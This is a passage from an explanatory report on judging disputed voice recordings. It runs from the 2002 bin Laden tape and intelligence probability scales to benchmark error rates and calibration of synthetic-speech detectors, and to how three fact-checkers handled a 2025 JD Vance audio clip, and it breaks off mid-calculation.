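In the tests, the program correctly rejected all 16 recordings of other people and wrongly rejected one of the 15 genuine ones, so it was right 30 times out of 31 (97%). The disputed tape scored just on the "not bin Laden" side of the threshold, and the analysis put the probability of an impostor at 55% to 60%.

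Bourlard gave a much higher number on France 2, saying he was 95% certain that bin Laden had not made the recording, according to Swissinfo's *Bin Laden tape "faked"*. The figure seems to have come from a rougher count of the tests. The Irish Times' *Bin Laden tape fake*, a report from the Guardian, says that the program recognised bin Laden in 19 of 20 known recordings, and that this left "only a five per cent risk of error" in the conclusion about the new one.

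France 2 does not appear to have distorted what Bourlard said, because he gave the Guardian the 5% figure too. Jean-François Bonastre, a French speech scientist, does recall in *1990-2020* (2020) that television programmes have sometimes broadcast the exact opposite of what a researcher meant.

### Why a 95% success rate did not make the verdict 95% certain

Bourlard confused the 5% chance that the program would reject a genuine recording with the chance that a rejected recording was genuine, which is the prosecutor's fallacy again. In IDIAP's tests the program rejected one in 15 genuine recordings and every recording of someone else, so a rejection was about 15 times more probable for an impostor than for bin Laden. If the two were equally likely before the test, a rejection would be wrong about 6% of the time, close to Bourlard's figure. If the context made bin Laden nine times likelier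 than an impostor before the test, a rejection would be wrong about 38% of the time.

Even this calculation treats every rejection alike, however close the recording came to the threshold. Koolwaaij and Boves, in *On the Use of Automatic Speaker Verification Systems in Forensic Casework*, warn that a system's error rates are averages over many trials and cannot show how certain one verdict is. Using a prior probability of 0.75, they compare two recordings that their own system would accept. The one that barely passed had about a 5% chance of being a false match, and the one that passed easily had almost none.

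The bin Laden tape barely failed, so the strength of the evidence against it depends on its score. If the program started with equal odds for both hypotheses, a 55% probability of an impostor corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2, and a 60% probability to 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Both ratios are very weak evidence. If the odds were nine to one for bin Laden before the test, a ratio of 1.5 against him reduces them to six to one, and the tape is still about 86% likely to be his.

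| What an editor takes from the Swiss test | Likelihood ratio for an impostor | Probability the voice is bin Laden's, starting from even odds | The same, starting from nine to one for bin Laden |
|---|---|---|---|
| "95% certain", as broadcast | 19 | 5% | 32% |
| A rejection, with the error rates from the tests | 15 | 6% | 38% |
| The tape's own score, at 60% | 1.5 | 40% | 86% |
| The tape's own score, at 55% | 1.2 | 45% | 88% |

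With the same context, the tape is probably fake according to the broadcast figure but probably genuine according to the Swiss score for the tape itself. The nine-to-one odds are only an illustration, but that score would outweigh the context only if the context favoured bin Laden by less than one and a half to one.

The error rates were uncertain because IDIAP had so few recordings. A program that wrongly rejected 20% of genuine recordings would reject at most one of 15 about a sixth of the time. One that wrongly accepted 17% of impostors would have about a 5% chance of accepting none of the 16.

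CNN reported that the speech had passed over a phone line at some point before it reached Al Jazeera, and this adds further doubt. When Koolwaaij and Boves compared two types of telephone microphone, one produced far more false rejections than the other, while false acceptances hardly changed. A bad line may therefore make a genuine speaker look like someone else. Bourlard replied that the known recordings included bin Laden on a walkie-talkie and a portable telephone, and that the program had recognised him in samples of even worse quality. That is a reasonable answer, but the program did reject one genuine recording.

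Bourlard became more cautious on 29 November, the day after the broadcast, when he called the test inconclusive (Bulman, 2002, *Swiss tests cast doubt on whether terror tape was from Bin Laden*). He said that he had had too few samples to build and test the model, and that "one mistake in 20 is not very reliable". If forced to choose, he would still have said that the speaker was not bin Laden. His colleague Samy Bengio had been careful from the start, saying in The Irish Times' *Experts cast doubt over 'bin Laden tape'* that the speaker "could be an impostor". Both men's remarks fit a score of 55% to 60% much better than the headline did.

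### The examiners who listened

American television networks asked Tom Owen, the private examiner who used spliced tapes to compare voices, for a second opinion. He compared the broadcast with a 1998 ABC News interview, one of the few samples of bin Laden's voice he considered fully verified. The two recordings had only about six words in common, and an identification required 20. Noise also covered most of the formants on his spectrogram. Owen said that no computer could identify a voice through the noise and that cleaning the tape would remove frequencies he needed.

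He therefore relied on his ear, listening for habits such as a whistle from a missing tooth or a swallow in mid-sentence, and concluded, "Same guy." He would not name the habits he had recognised, in case he helped an impostor copy them. That was prudent, but it meant nobody could check his conclusion or compare it with another examiner's.

Listening is a weak safeguard against an impostor, who is trying to deceive the listener. A later IDIAP study, *Can a Professional Imitator Fool a GMM-Based Speaker Verification System?*, tested a speaker-recognition program against a professional imitator. The program resisted his imitations even in cases where people could not tell them from the real voice. If the main worry about the 2002 tape was a good mimic, IDIAP had chosen the better tool. But such a program can still reject a genuine speaker who has a poor telephone line or a cold.

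Other examiners also disagreed. The French magazine *L'Express* consulted Bernard Gautheron, a phonetician in Paris, who found a "very strong probability" that the tape was authentic. He told Swissinfo that bin Laden's speech had tics that computers did not take into account. In Slovenia, researchers who analysed the tape for national television found that the voice sounded very similar to bin Laden's, but that machine analysis showed important differences from older recordings. The Jožef Stefan Institute's *Osama bin Laden* explains that they could not decide whether the speaker was bin Laden in poor health or an imitator. They thought that the Americans had perhaps relied too much on listening, and that the Swiss had relied too much on the machine and overlooked illness. Given the quality of the tape, this inconclusive finding was the most defensible of those made public, though the least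 useful to broadcasters.

### What analysts mean by "almost certainly"

Intelligence analysts can rarely decline to answer, because the people they advise must act anyway, but they can state how likely a judgement is to be right. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, wanted them to use words with fixed meanings. In 1951 his office had written that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what odds that meant, and was startled when he said about 65 to 35 in favour. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, and their odds ranged from 20–80 to 80–20. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he proposed a short list of terms with a numerical range for each.

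Kent's numbers never became a general rule, and in 2002 American agencies had no common scale for expressing probability. Congress ordered standards for analysis in 2004, after intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's weapons. The Director of National Intelligence issued them in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203, too late to bind the analysts who examined the bin Laden tape. A 2015 revision attached percentages to words of probability. Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for government analysts there, publishes a similar scale called the probability yardstick.

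| Kent, 1964 | US Directive 203, since 2015 | UK probability yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% or more |
| No separate term | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: 55–75% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40–50% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% |
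| No separate term | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% |
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: 5% or less |

The British scale leaves gaps between most of its bands so that analysts do not argue over whether a probability is 79% or 81%. Researchers have also run experiments to test whether readers understand such probability terms as the writers intend.

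If the context alone favoured bin Laden by nine to one, he was 90% likely to be the speaker before anyone played the tape, which already counts as "almost certain" on Kent's scale. The American scale requires at least 95%, or odds of 19 to one. To reach that, the voice evidence had to be only about 2.1 times as probable if bin Laden was speaking than if someone else was. The officials' "almost certainly" in 2002 could therefore have been a fair summary of the whole case even if the voice comparison had contributed very little, and they did not say how much it had contributed.

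Directive 203 also requires analysts to separate likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that a judgement is true, and confidence describes how good its basis is, including the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Under this rule, one sentence would say that the Swiss result made the speaker likely to be an impostor, and another would state low confidence because the tape was poor and the tests were few. Even then, "likely" would overstate the result, since the word covers probabilities from 55% to 80%.

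### The fabricated election videos of 2024

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were working under the directive when they exposed a series of fabricated videos in joint statements before the November 2024 US presidential election. On 25 October they attributed to Russian influence actors a video that appeared to show someone tearing up ballots in Pennsylvania. On 1 November they did the same for a video in which supposed Haitian immigrants claimed to be voting illegally in several Georgia counties, and for one that accused a person linked to the Democratic ticket of taking a bribe.

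The agencies wrote that they "assessed" the Pennsylvania and Georgia videos to be Russian work, based on information available to them and on the earlier activities of Russian influence actors, including other videos. The statements contained no word from the probability scale and no confidence level, so a reader could not tell whether the agencies were 80% or 99% sure. The agencies also did not say what the information was, which people had made the videos, or whether anyone had examined the files. They described the videos as "manufactured", which can mean staged with actors or generated by AI, so a newspaper could not accurately cite the statements as proof of a deepfake.

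But election officials in Pennsylvania had already rejected the ballot video, and Georgia's secretary of state had called the other video false. These officials knew their own ballots and voter records, and reporters could question them. Only the claim that Russians were responsible depended on secret information. The bin Laden tape had no comparable officials to check it, and the identification of the speaker depended largely on evidence that the agencies kept secret.

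### Judgements that outsiders cannot check

The CIA authenticated another bin Laden tape in January 2006, only four hours after its release. Steve Cain, the private examiner whose testimony the judge had excluded in *Angleton*, complained in *Bin Laden Tape Won't Raise Security Levels* (Smith, 2006) that "they don't publish their findings." He wanted to see which words had matched and which had not. His own report in *Angleton* had listed only the words that differed, but his complaint was sound, because nobody can find an error in a comparison they are not allowed to see. The CIA said it had "high confidence" in the match, a term that under the later American standard describes the basis of a judgement, not its likelihood.

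The usual defence of secrecy is that disclosure would expose sources. If analysts compared a broadcast with intercepted telephone calls, publishing the comparison would reveal to al-Qaeda which calls the analysts had heard. Publishing a list of telltale speech habits would help an impostor, as Owen feared. Classified NSA newsletters that became public in 2018 make the defence more plausible. In *Public Enemy No. 1 Speaks!* (Cusmariu, 2006), an NSA technical director explains that analysts could build a model of a voice from several intercepts and compare a new recording with it.

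Yet the same newsletter shows how secrecy can keep a method from being questioned. Cusmariu reports that software compared a tape of April 2006 with an earlier message and displayed "99% confidence", which he calls a perfect match. He mentions no test of how often the program was right when it displayed that figure on similar recordings. He also describes a bin Laden recording from October 2003 that was too poor to give credible results. After analysts ran it through enhancement software, he says, it too matched perfectly. An outside expert would have asked whether the software had ever been tried on other men's voices, and whether enhancement made them match as well. Owen, for one, believed that cleaning a tape destroyed information needed for identification.

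An agency could publish its software's error rates without revealing any intercepted call by testing the software on public recordings of similar quality. The scientists who built the NSA's tools were willing to discuss the technology's limits in public. *Technology that Identifies People by the Sound of Their Voices* (Cusmariu, 2006) reports that MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed the tools under contract. Two of the laboratory's researchers signed *Person Authentication by Voice* (Bonastre, Bimbot and colleagues, 2003), which warned that no automatic method or human expert could say with certainty who was speaking on a recording. They thought this especially true of short, noisy recordings made over unknown channels, a fair description of the November tape.

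Independent laboratories could have supplied some of the missing scrutiny, but few wanted to. Dawn reported that every French laboratory France 2 approached had refused, with a suggestion that it was not in their interest to second-guess the Americans. In February 2003 Al Jazeera broadcast another tape, which American officials called "probably" bin Laden's. Hughes reported in *Swiss won't verify "bin Laden" tape* that IDIAP declined to analyse it. The institute said it had tested the first tape mainly out of scientific curiosity, and that with such poor sound and so few samples of bin Laden's voice, nobody was ever likely to authenticate it properly.

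## How often detectors and listeners are wrong about synthetic speech

IDIAP judged the bin Laden tape with a program it had tested on 31 recordings. Developers now test synthesis detectors on hundreds of thousands. The best programs in one large contest were wrong about 3% to 4% of the time on the contest's recordings, and usually 10% to 27% of the time on other collections. People do worse. In a 2026 experiment whose participants included judges and lawyers, listeners did no better than chance on audio.

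### From waveform to score

A synthesis detector takes in a sound file and returns one number. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, describe two standard detectors, RawNet2 and AASIST, which they gave to contest entrants as programs to beat. Both work in much the same way:

1. The program takes four seconds of the waveform, the record of how air pressure changed at the microphone. At 16,000 measurements a second, that is 64,000 numbers.
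2. Filters split the sound into frequency bands, and layers of a neural network turn the bands into features, which are numerical summaries of patterns in frequency and time.
3. A classifier, the last part of the network, combines the features into a single score. Developers train the whole network on clips labelled genuine or synthetic, adjusting it until the two groups get different scores.
4. Whoever runs the program compares the score with a threshold and calls the clip synthetic if it falls on the wrong side.

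The network learns whichever patterns separated real from synthetic recordings in training, and some of these patterns, such as a difference in microphones, may have nothing to do with synthesis. Many newer detectors replace the second step with a large network already trained on huge amounts of ordinary speech, and average the scores of several programs.

In choosing a threshold, the contest's organisers assumed that 5% of clips are synthetic and that missing a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine clip. Under the rule for asserting "synthetic", a detector with those settings should flag a clip once the probability that it is synthetic passes 1/(1 + 10), or 9%. That may suit a bank screening phone calls, but an editor whose threshold is 90% should not report a clip as synthetic just because the bank's detector flagged it.

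### Equal error rate and AUC

Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance with two figures. Suppose a program scores ten clips, where a higher score means a clip is more likely to be synthetic.

| Clips | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five synthetic | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 |
| Five genuine | 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the program misses one of the five synthetic clips and wrongly flags one of the five genuine clips, so both error rates are 20%. The rate at which the two match is called the equal error rate, or EER. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive, but the program misses two synthetic clips.

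The AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not require a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen synthetic clip scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. The ten clips make 25 such pairs, and the synthetic clip scores higher in 22, so the AUC is 0.88. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

EER and AUC depend only on the order of the scores. If the program divided every score by ten, both would stay the same, although the top clip would score 9.5% instead of 95%. A low EER therefore doesn't justify reading a score as a probability. At the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates are equal, a flag has a likelihood ratio of (1 − EER)/EER, which is about 29 for an EER of 3.3% and less than 5 for an EER of 17.3%.

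### Recordings from the internet

Detectors that do well on standard test collections can fail on the recordings people share. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected material that people had flagged as possibly fake during 2024, on social media or by submitting it to TrueMedia.org, a free detection service. The audio part contains 1,110 genuine and 710 fake items in 42 languages. A team of seven labelled the material by tracing original sources, reading fact-checks and looking for signs of manipulation.

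The researchers ran three open-source audio detectors on the collection, then retrained them on 60% of it and tested them on the rest.

| Detector | AUC on its original benchmark | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | AUC after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

The programs' performance fell by 48% on average, to about the level of guessing. AASIST did slightly worse than guessing because it tended to rate genuine clips as more synthetic than the fakes. P3 labeled every clip synthetic, including all the genuine ones.

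Commercial detectors did much better. The best of eight was 89% accurate and caught 84% of the fakes. Its published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of genuine items, so its flags had a likelihood ratio of about 13.

That result probably makes the commercial programs look more accurate than they are. When the labellers could not tell from its sources whether an audio-only clip was real, they called it fake only if they had some other reason for suspicion and at least two commercial detectors also rated it fake. A clone that those detectors missed could not be labelled fake this way. The labellers also dropped items they could not resolve, including those where the speaker was off camera and nobody could find an original source. Leaked phone calls usually fall into this group, so the collection is weakest on the recordings most relevant to this report.

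Chandra and colleagues conclude that even the best programs are less accurate than human forensic analysts, whose accuracy they estimate at 90% or more. They base that estimate on how often the labellers agreed with their team leader, who reviewed a tenth of the items and disagreed on 7.9% of the audio. But a labeller and the leader could both be fooled by the same clone, so the agreement rate measures consistency and may overstate accuracy.

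*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) still cites the collection among the main tests on circulating material, along with audits of commercial tools on political deepfakes that found a similar gap.

### The 2025 and 2026 results

*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results of the 2024 contest of the same name, which 53 teams entered. The detection track had 138,688 genuine clips and 542,086 synthetic ones made with 16 methods that did not appear in the training data. Seven of the methods added processing designed to fool a detector or a speaker-recognition system. All the speech was in English and came from people reading audiobooks aloud.

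After the contest, the organisers asked the teams behind the top five systems in the less restricted category to test them on older collections, and four agreed. Each test used 3,000 genuine and 3,000 synthetic clips.

| Collection | Lowest EER of the four systems | Highest EER |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4% | 12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% | 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021 (two sets) | 10.6% | 25.6% |
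| In-the-Wild (celebrities and politicians online) | 6.9% | 14.7% |

The systems did worse on fakes from 2015 than on those from 2024, so a detector that catches fakes from the latest generators may still miss those from a cruder one. The system with the highest error rate on the 2019 collection had the lowest on In-the-Wild.

The SAFE challenge (Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues, 2025, *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge*) tested detectors in conditions closer to those facing someone with an unfamiliar file. Entrants never saw the recordings and did not know which generators the organisers had used. They submitted programs, which the organisers ran on 4,200 genuine clips from 21 sources, such as podcasts, phone calls, old radio and digitised cassettes, and on synthetic clips from 13 generators. In the second task, the organisers compressed, resampled or otherwise processed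 the synthetic clips. In the third, they "laundered" them by adding car noise or echo, or by playing them through a loudspeaker and recording the result.

The table below shows the results for the best system, from the Politecnico di Milano. The last two columns are likelihood ratios for synthetic against genuine speech, calculated from the system's error rates.

| Synthetic clips | Caught | Genuine clips wrongly flagged | Ratio if flagged | Ratio if not flagged |
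|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | 79% | 5% | 16 | 0.22 |
| Processed | 67% | 7% | 9.6 | 0.35 |
| Laundered | 39% | 8% | 4.9 | 0.66 |

Even in the hardest task, a flag remained useful evidence that a clip was synthetic, but a clean result was not useful evidence that it was genuine. A laundered clip that is equally likely to be synthetic or genuine before the test is still 40% likely to be synthetic if the program does not flag it.

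The SAFE organisers processed only the synthetic clips, so these figures don't cover genuine recordings that have been processed. A genuine recording that has been through two messaging apps and a loudspeaker might set off false alarms much more often than 5% to 8% of the time.

The teams also received months of feedback before reaching their published scores. The Milan team's first submission had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on synthetic and genuine clips) of 52%, barely better than guessing, and its last reached 87%. No team reached 65% on its first attempt. An examiner with one disputed file gets no feedback, so the early scores may be a better guide to accuracy on a new kind of recording.

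SAFE, the most recent of these three tests, used generators available in spring 2025, so none of the three measures how detectors perform on the voice generators of late 2026.

### Why two detectors disagree about one clip

Some detectors disagree only because they set different thresholds for calling a clip synthetic. In SAFE's first task, a system from Hangzhou Dianzi University wrongly flagged 51% of genuine clips, against 5% for the Milan system. The Hangzhou developers argued that missing a fake is usually worse than raising a false alarm. The two systems could easily give different answers about the same genuine podcast.

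The fakes used in training matter more. By calculation from the SAFE averages, the Milan system caught about 99% of clips from ElevenLabs but only 41% of those from Edge, a newer and less familiar generator. According to *Harder or Different?* (2024), a detector may fail because new fakes are better or because they carry different traces from the ones it learned. The study attributes almost all of the lost accuracy on one ASVspoof 2021 collection to the different traces. The Deepfake-Eval-2024 results fit this, since retraining the same three programs on relevant examples restored most of their performance.

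A fake can also be hard to detect because its generation method is unfamiliar to the detector, even if it sounds poor. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026), a survey, identifies unseen generation methods as the field's hardest problem, including methods that do not produce high-quality speech. Among ASVspoof 5 entrants restricted to the contest's own training data, the hardest generator to detect was MaryTTS, an old system that joins snippets of recorded speech. For entrants allowed to use networks pre-trained on outside speech, it was one of the easiest.

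Detectors also differ over which genuine speech they wrongly flag. The Milan system had a 5% false-positive rate in SAFE, but about half of its false alarms came from one of the 21 sources, a corpus of Arabic speech. It flagged roughly 55% of those clips and almost none from most other sources. A system from Purdue University flagged nearly all the Arabic clips and about 60% of clips from a Russian audiobook, of which the Milan system flagged about 1%. Trapeznikov and colleagues suggest that these errors occur because widely spoken languages dominate the training data. This is plausible for the Purdue system, but the Milan system handled Russian, Japanese and Mandarin well, so something else about the Arabic corpus may have caused its errors. Whatever the cause, an Arabic speaker accused on the basis of the 5% figure would have good reason to object.

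Compression can make synthetic speech harder or easier to detect, and the effect is hard to predict. When the organisers processed synthetic clips with Opus, a codec (compression method) for internet audio, the Milan system's catch rate fell to about 45%. After one neural codec, which uses a neural network to compress sound, the rate rose to about 97%, probably because neural codecs leave traces like those of a voice generator. Genuine speech sent through a neural codec may therefore look synthetic. Wang and colleagues raise the same concern about software that uses neural networks to clean up speech, and they think the definition of "spoofed" speech needs rethinking.

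Noise, music and silence also lower accuracy. In SAFE, adding random noise to synthetic clips cut the Milan system's detection rate to about 47%. In Chandra and colleagues' test of 2,000 four-second segments, their retrained detectors were about 18% less accurate when music played in the background, mostly because they missed more fakes. They were also about 7% less accurate on speech in languages other than English, and 35% less accurate on segments with no sound.

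A detector that analyzes four seconds at a time splits a 23-second clip into about six segments. One segment might score 0.9 and the next 0.2, and developers can combine the scores by taking the average, the highest score or a majority vote. Averaging can hide a synthetic segment in a partly faked recording, so Malinka and colleagues want laboratories to validate detectors on segments as well as on whole recordings.

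Voice conversion software changes the voice in a recording to someone else's, so the words and much of the timing come from a human performance. ASVspoof 5 included converted speech, but SAFE used only text-to-speech generators, so a detector that did well in SAFE may miss a clip made by converting an actor's voice.

With this many causes, disagreement is normal. If the Milan and Purdue systems made their errors independently, they would disagree on about 36% of SAFE's unprocessed fakes and 23% of its genuine clips. Counting votes is a mistake because the two programs are not equally reliable. Under the same assumption of independence, if Milan flags a clip and Purdue does not, the combined likelihood ratio is 16 × 0.33, or about 5 in favour of synthesis. If Purdue flags it and Milan does not, the ratio is 3.7 × 0.22, or about 0.8, which is very slight evidence that the clip is genuine. An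 editor who reports only that "one of two detectors flagged the clip" leaves out this difference.

### How well people can tell

Early listening tests gave modest grounds for trusting listeners. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, played genuine and synthetic speech in English and Mandarin to 529 people. Listeners were right 73% of the time, and hearing examples of deepfakes first helped only slightly. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* cites two other studies with almost the same result, 72% for political speeches and 73% among more than 1,200 people. If listeners with 73% accuracy err equally often on genuine and synthetic clips, one listener's opinion that a clip is fake has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7.

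Those figures depend on the generator. Malinka and colleagues compared their two forensic examiners with 82 ordinary listeners on the same English recordings. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when people miss fakes or flag genuine speech. On recordings made entirely by YourTTS, an open-source system from 2022, the public scored 0.92 and the examiners 0.97. On recordings from a 2024 version of ElevenLabs, the public scored 0.48 and the examiners 0.79. When only one sentence in four was synthetic, the examiners caught 7 of 18 ElevenLabs sentences, and they scored lower than the public on partial fakes made with YourTTS. Professional training clearly helped in only one of the four conditions.

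YourTTS, which people found easy to detect, was the hardest generator for ASVspoof 5 entrants who could use outside training data. In SAFE, the best program caught nearly every ElevenLabs clip. People and programs were tested on different recordings and generator versions, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is a reason to think that they miss different fakes and that it is worth checking one against the other.

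Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) carries the abstract of a study by three legal scholars at Florida State University. They asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. Participants did slightly worse than chance overall, scoring at chance on images and audio and below it on video and text. They too readily accepted synthetic audio as genuine and dismissed genuine video as fabricated. Legal training made no difference.

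Their confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy, since they were surest about the medium they judged worst. The Czech examiners, by contrast, made none of their errors with high certainty, which suggests that practice may teach people when to doubt themselves even if it does not always teach them the right answer. Only some of the 28 items were audio, so the chance-level result for sound depends heavily on which clips the researchers picked. But however sure a juror feels, a judgment no more accurate than chance has a likelihood ratio of 1.

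*Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (PYMNTS, 2026), which summarises a New York Times profile, reports that the digital forensics expert Hany Farid has begun to fail his own tests. "I feel like I'm going blind," he said. He also told a class at Berkeley that he remained confident in his abilities but that each investigation takes time. Both remarks can be true if the first is about what he can see and hear unaided and the second about what he can establish with analysis. But analysis may be too slow for a newsroom, because he estimated that a fake has its effect within about 20 minutes.

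### Turning a score into a likelihood ratio

To use a detector score as evidence, an examiner must know how often genuine and synthetic recordings like the disputed one get that score. Calibration uses these frequencies to convert scores into likelihood ratios.

ASVspoof 5 shows that a detector can separate real from fake speech well but still misclassify clips if its scores are not calibrated. The organisers encouraged teams to submit log-likelihood ratios, in which zero is neutral. The system that best separated real from fake speech in the open category instead returned numbers between 0 and 1, probably meant as probabilities. Every score was above the organisers' fixed threshold of about −0.64, so the system would have passed every clip as genuine. Submissions were also measured by Cllr, which penalises misleading likelihood ratios and equals 1 for a system that provides no information.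 Another system with calibrated scores had a Cllr of 0.2, while some top systems were close to 1.

Wang and colleagues largely corrected the faulty scores by converting each probability y to log odds, log(y/(1 − y)), so 0.9 becomes 2.2 and 0.1 becomes −2.2. The log odds equal the log of the likelihood ratio only if the probability assumes equal numbers of real and fake clips. Otherwise the examiner has to remove the assumed base rate.

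A more general method fits a straight line, so that the log-likelihood ratio is a × score + b. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) uses this among other methods, and stresses that the calibration recordings must resemble the test recordings as closely as possible. For example, suppose scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for genuine clips and 2 for synthetic ones. The log-likelihood ratio is then 2 × score − 2, and a score of 3 gives a likelihood ratio of e⁴, or about 55. Now suppose that a poor phone line raises the average score of genuine speech from 0 to 1. The correct log-likelihood ratio becomes score − 1.5, and the same score of 3 gives a likelihood ratio of only about 4.5. An examiner who calibrated on clean speech would overstate the evidence about twelvefold.

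The number of test recordings also limits how strong a result an examiner can report. If a detector wrongly flags none of 100 genuine clips, its true false-positive rate could still be about 3%, so the test cannot support a likelihood ratio much above 30 for a flagged clip.

Malinka and colleagues say that a laboratory examining a disputed recording should first check whether anyone has validated the detector on similar recordings. If not, the laboratory should collect genuine speech and make synthetic speech under conditions like those of the case, then use both to validate and calibrate the detector. If it retrains the detector, it must test it on recordings not used in training. It should report whether the speech is synthetic separately from who is speaking, and report "inconclusive" if it cannot obtain suitable material.

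This is feasible for a speaker with many public recordings, but it is slow, and the laboratory has to guess which generator the forger used. Malinka and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that they knew of no established forensic workflow that gives courts separate, validated findings on identity and origin, and they had not tested their own procedure.

### Will detection keep working?

In *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025) argue that detectors cannot catch up because each new device, codec, setting or generator can combine with all the existing ones, so gaps in the training data grow faster than anyone can fill them. A laboratory would need examples of 5,187 combinations to cover SAFE's 13 generators, 19 processing conditions and 21 kinds of recording. A forger needs only one combination that the developers missed, so a detector's worst case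 matters more than its average. Berisha and colleagues also found that newer generators remove the flaws detectors rely on, and that conversational speech, such as interviews and video calls, is the hardest to protect. They conclude that nobody should base a high-stakes decision on detection alone.

However, detectors improve quickly when developers have relevant examples. Retraining raised the AUC of three failed programs from about 0.5 to 0.9, and pre-trained speech networks substantially cut errors across ASVspoof 5. A detector can also help with one recording without being good on average. Under Malinka and colleagues' procedure, the laboratory needs to cover only the conditions of the case, not all 5,187 combinations.

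Berisha and colleagues are right that a decision cannot rest on detection alone, but that does not mean detection will soon be useless. As generators improve, detectors catch a smaller share of fakes, which weakens the evidence from a clean result much more than the evidence from a flag. If a detector catches only 20% of new fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine recordings, a flag still has a likelihood ratio of 20. The absence of a flag has a ratio of 0.8, which makes it very weak evidence that a recording is genuine. The value of a flag depends on keeping the false positive rate at 1%, which will become harder as more genuine calls pass through neural codecs and speech-cleaning software.

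## The JD Vance clip of 2025: one recording, three fact-checkers

In March 2025 a muffled recording spread online in which a voice like US vice-president JD Vance's complained about Elon Musk, who was then leading the Trump administration's cuts to the federal government. Within three days the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW) and two American fact-checking sites, PolitiFact and Lead Stories, had checked it with detection software. The tools' scores ranged from 47% to 100%. DW called the clip "Likely fake", PolitiFact rated the claim that it was a leak "False", and Lead Stories wrote in its headline that it "Is AI According To Detection Tools". None of them found an original file or identified who made the clip.

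### How the clip spread

The speaker never names Musk, but complains about a man from South Africa who is "cosplaying" as an American leader and behaves as if voters had elected him. Schenk's article for Lead Stories, *Leaked J.D. Vance Audio With Musk Criticism Is AI* (2025), traced the clip to a TikTok post by an account called Joseiitalia at 17:50 GMT on 23 March, with a caption that spelled the vice-president's name "Vence". The post had 1.9 million views by the next day, when it disappeared, according to NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. A copy on X drew another 1.4 million views in a day. The Daily Dot's *‘Leaked’ audio of JD Vance bashing Musk blows up online* counted dozens of copies on YouTube and quoted TikTok users who suspected AI and others who took the clip as real. A writer for the liberal site Daily Kos conceded that nobody had verified the recording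 but wrote, "until demonstrated otherwise, I'm saying this is Vance."

William Martin, Vance's communications director, wrote on X on 23 March that the audio was "100% fake and most certainly not the Vice President." Vance called it "a fake AI-generated clip" the next day.

### Three checks

Schenk was testing the clip less than 15 hours after the TikTok post. A browser extension from the company Hiya gave it an authenticity score of 9 out of 100 and labeled it "likely a deepfake". He also submitted it to DeepFake-O-Meter, a free platform at the University at Buffalo that runs several detectors on one file. Those tests finished after he had published, and he added an update saying they indicated the audio was most likely AI-generated.

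PolitiFact consulted an expert the same day. *Why you should be skeptical of that 'leaked' audio of JD Vance* (Abels, 2025) reports that V.S. Subrahmanian, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, isolated the voice from the background noise and ran 20 detection algorithms on it. Seven gave a higher probability that the clip was "likely fake" and 13 gave a lower one. Abels doesn't report the probabilities, so the lower ones could have been 60% or 10%. Subrahmanian concluded that the clip was likely fabricated and "possibly generated via artificial intelligence."

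DW published *Audio of JD Vance criticizing Elon Musk real?*, written with the fact-checkers of the German network ARD, on 26 March 2025. The tools on the Buffalo platform gave a 90% to 100% likelihood that the clip was fake. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security research institute, put it at 81% with its own detector. Hiya's extension gave 47%. At DW's request, digital forensics specialist Hany Farid compared the voice with Vance's usual speech and found the clip "likely inauthentic".

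Detectors often disagree because they were trained on different data and handle noise differently, but DW and Schenk used the same Hiya extension. If an authenticity score of 9 corresponds to a 91% chance of AI, its two results for what was supposedly one recording were 44 points apart. The two outlets may have tested different copies, since Abels noticed that some X accounts seemed to have added distortion. They may also have tested different parts of the clip, or Hiya may have changed its software in those two days. Someone who read only one of the articles would not learn how unstable the score was.

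### Four detectors that agree

It is tempting to treat a row of high scores as a row of witnesses. Suppose four detectors each catch 80% of fakes and wrongly flag 20% of genuine recordings, so that a flag from any one of them has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. If all four flag a clip and they err independently, the ratios multiply:

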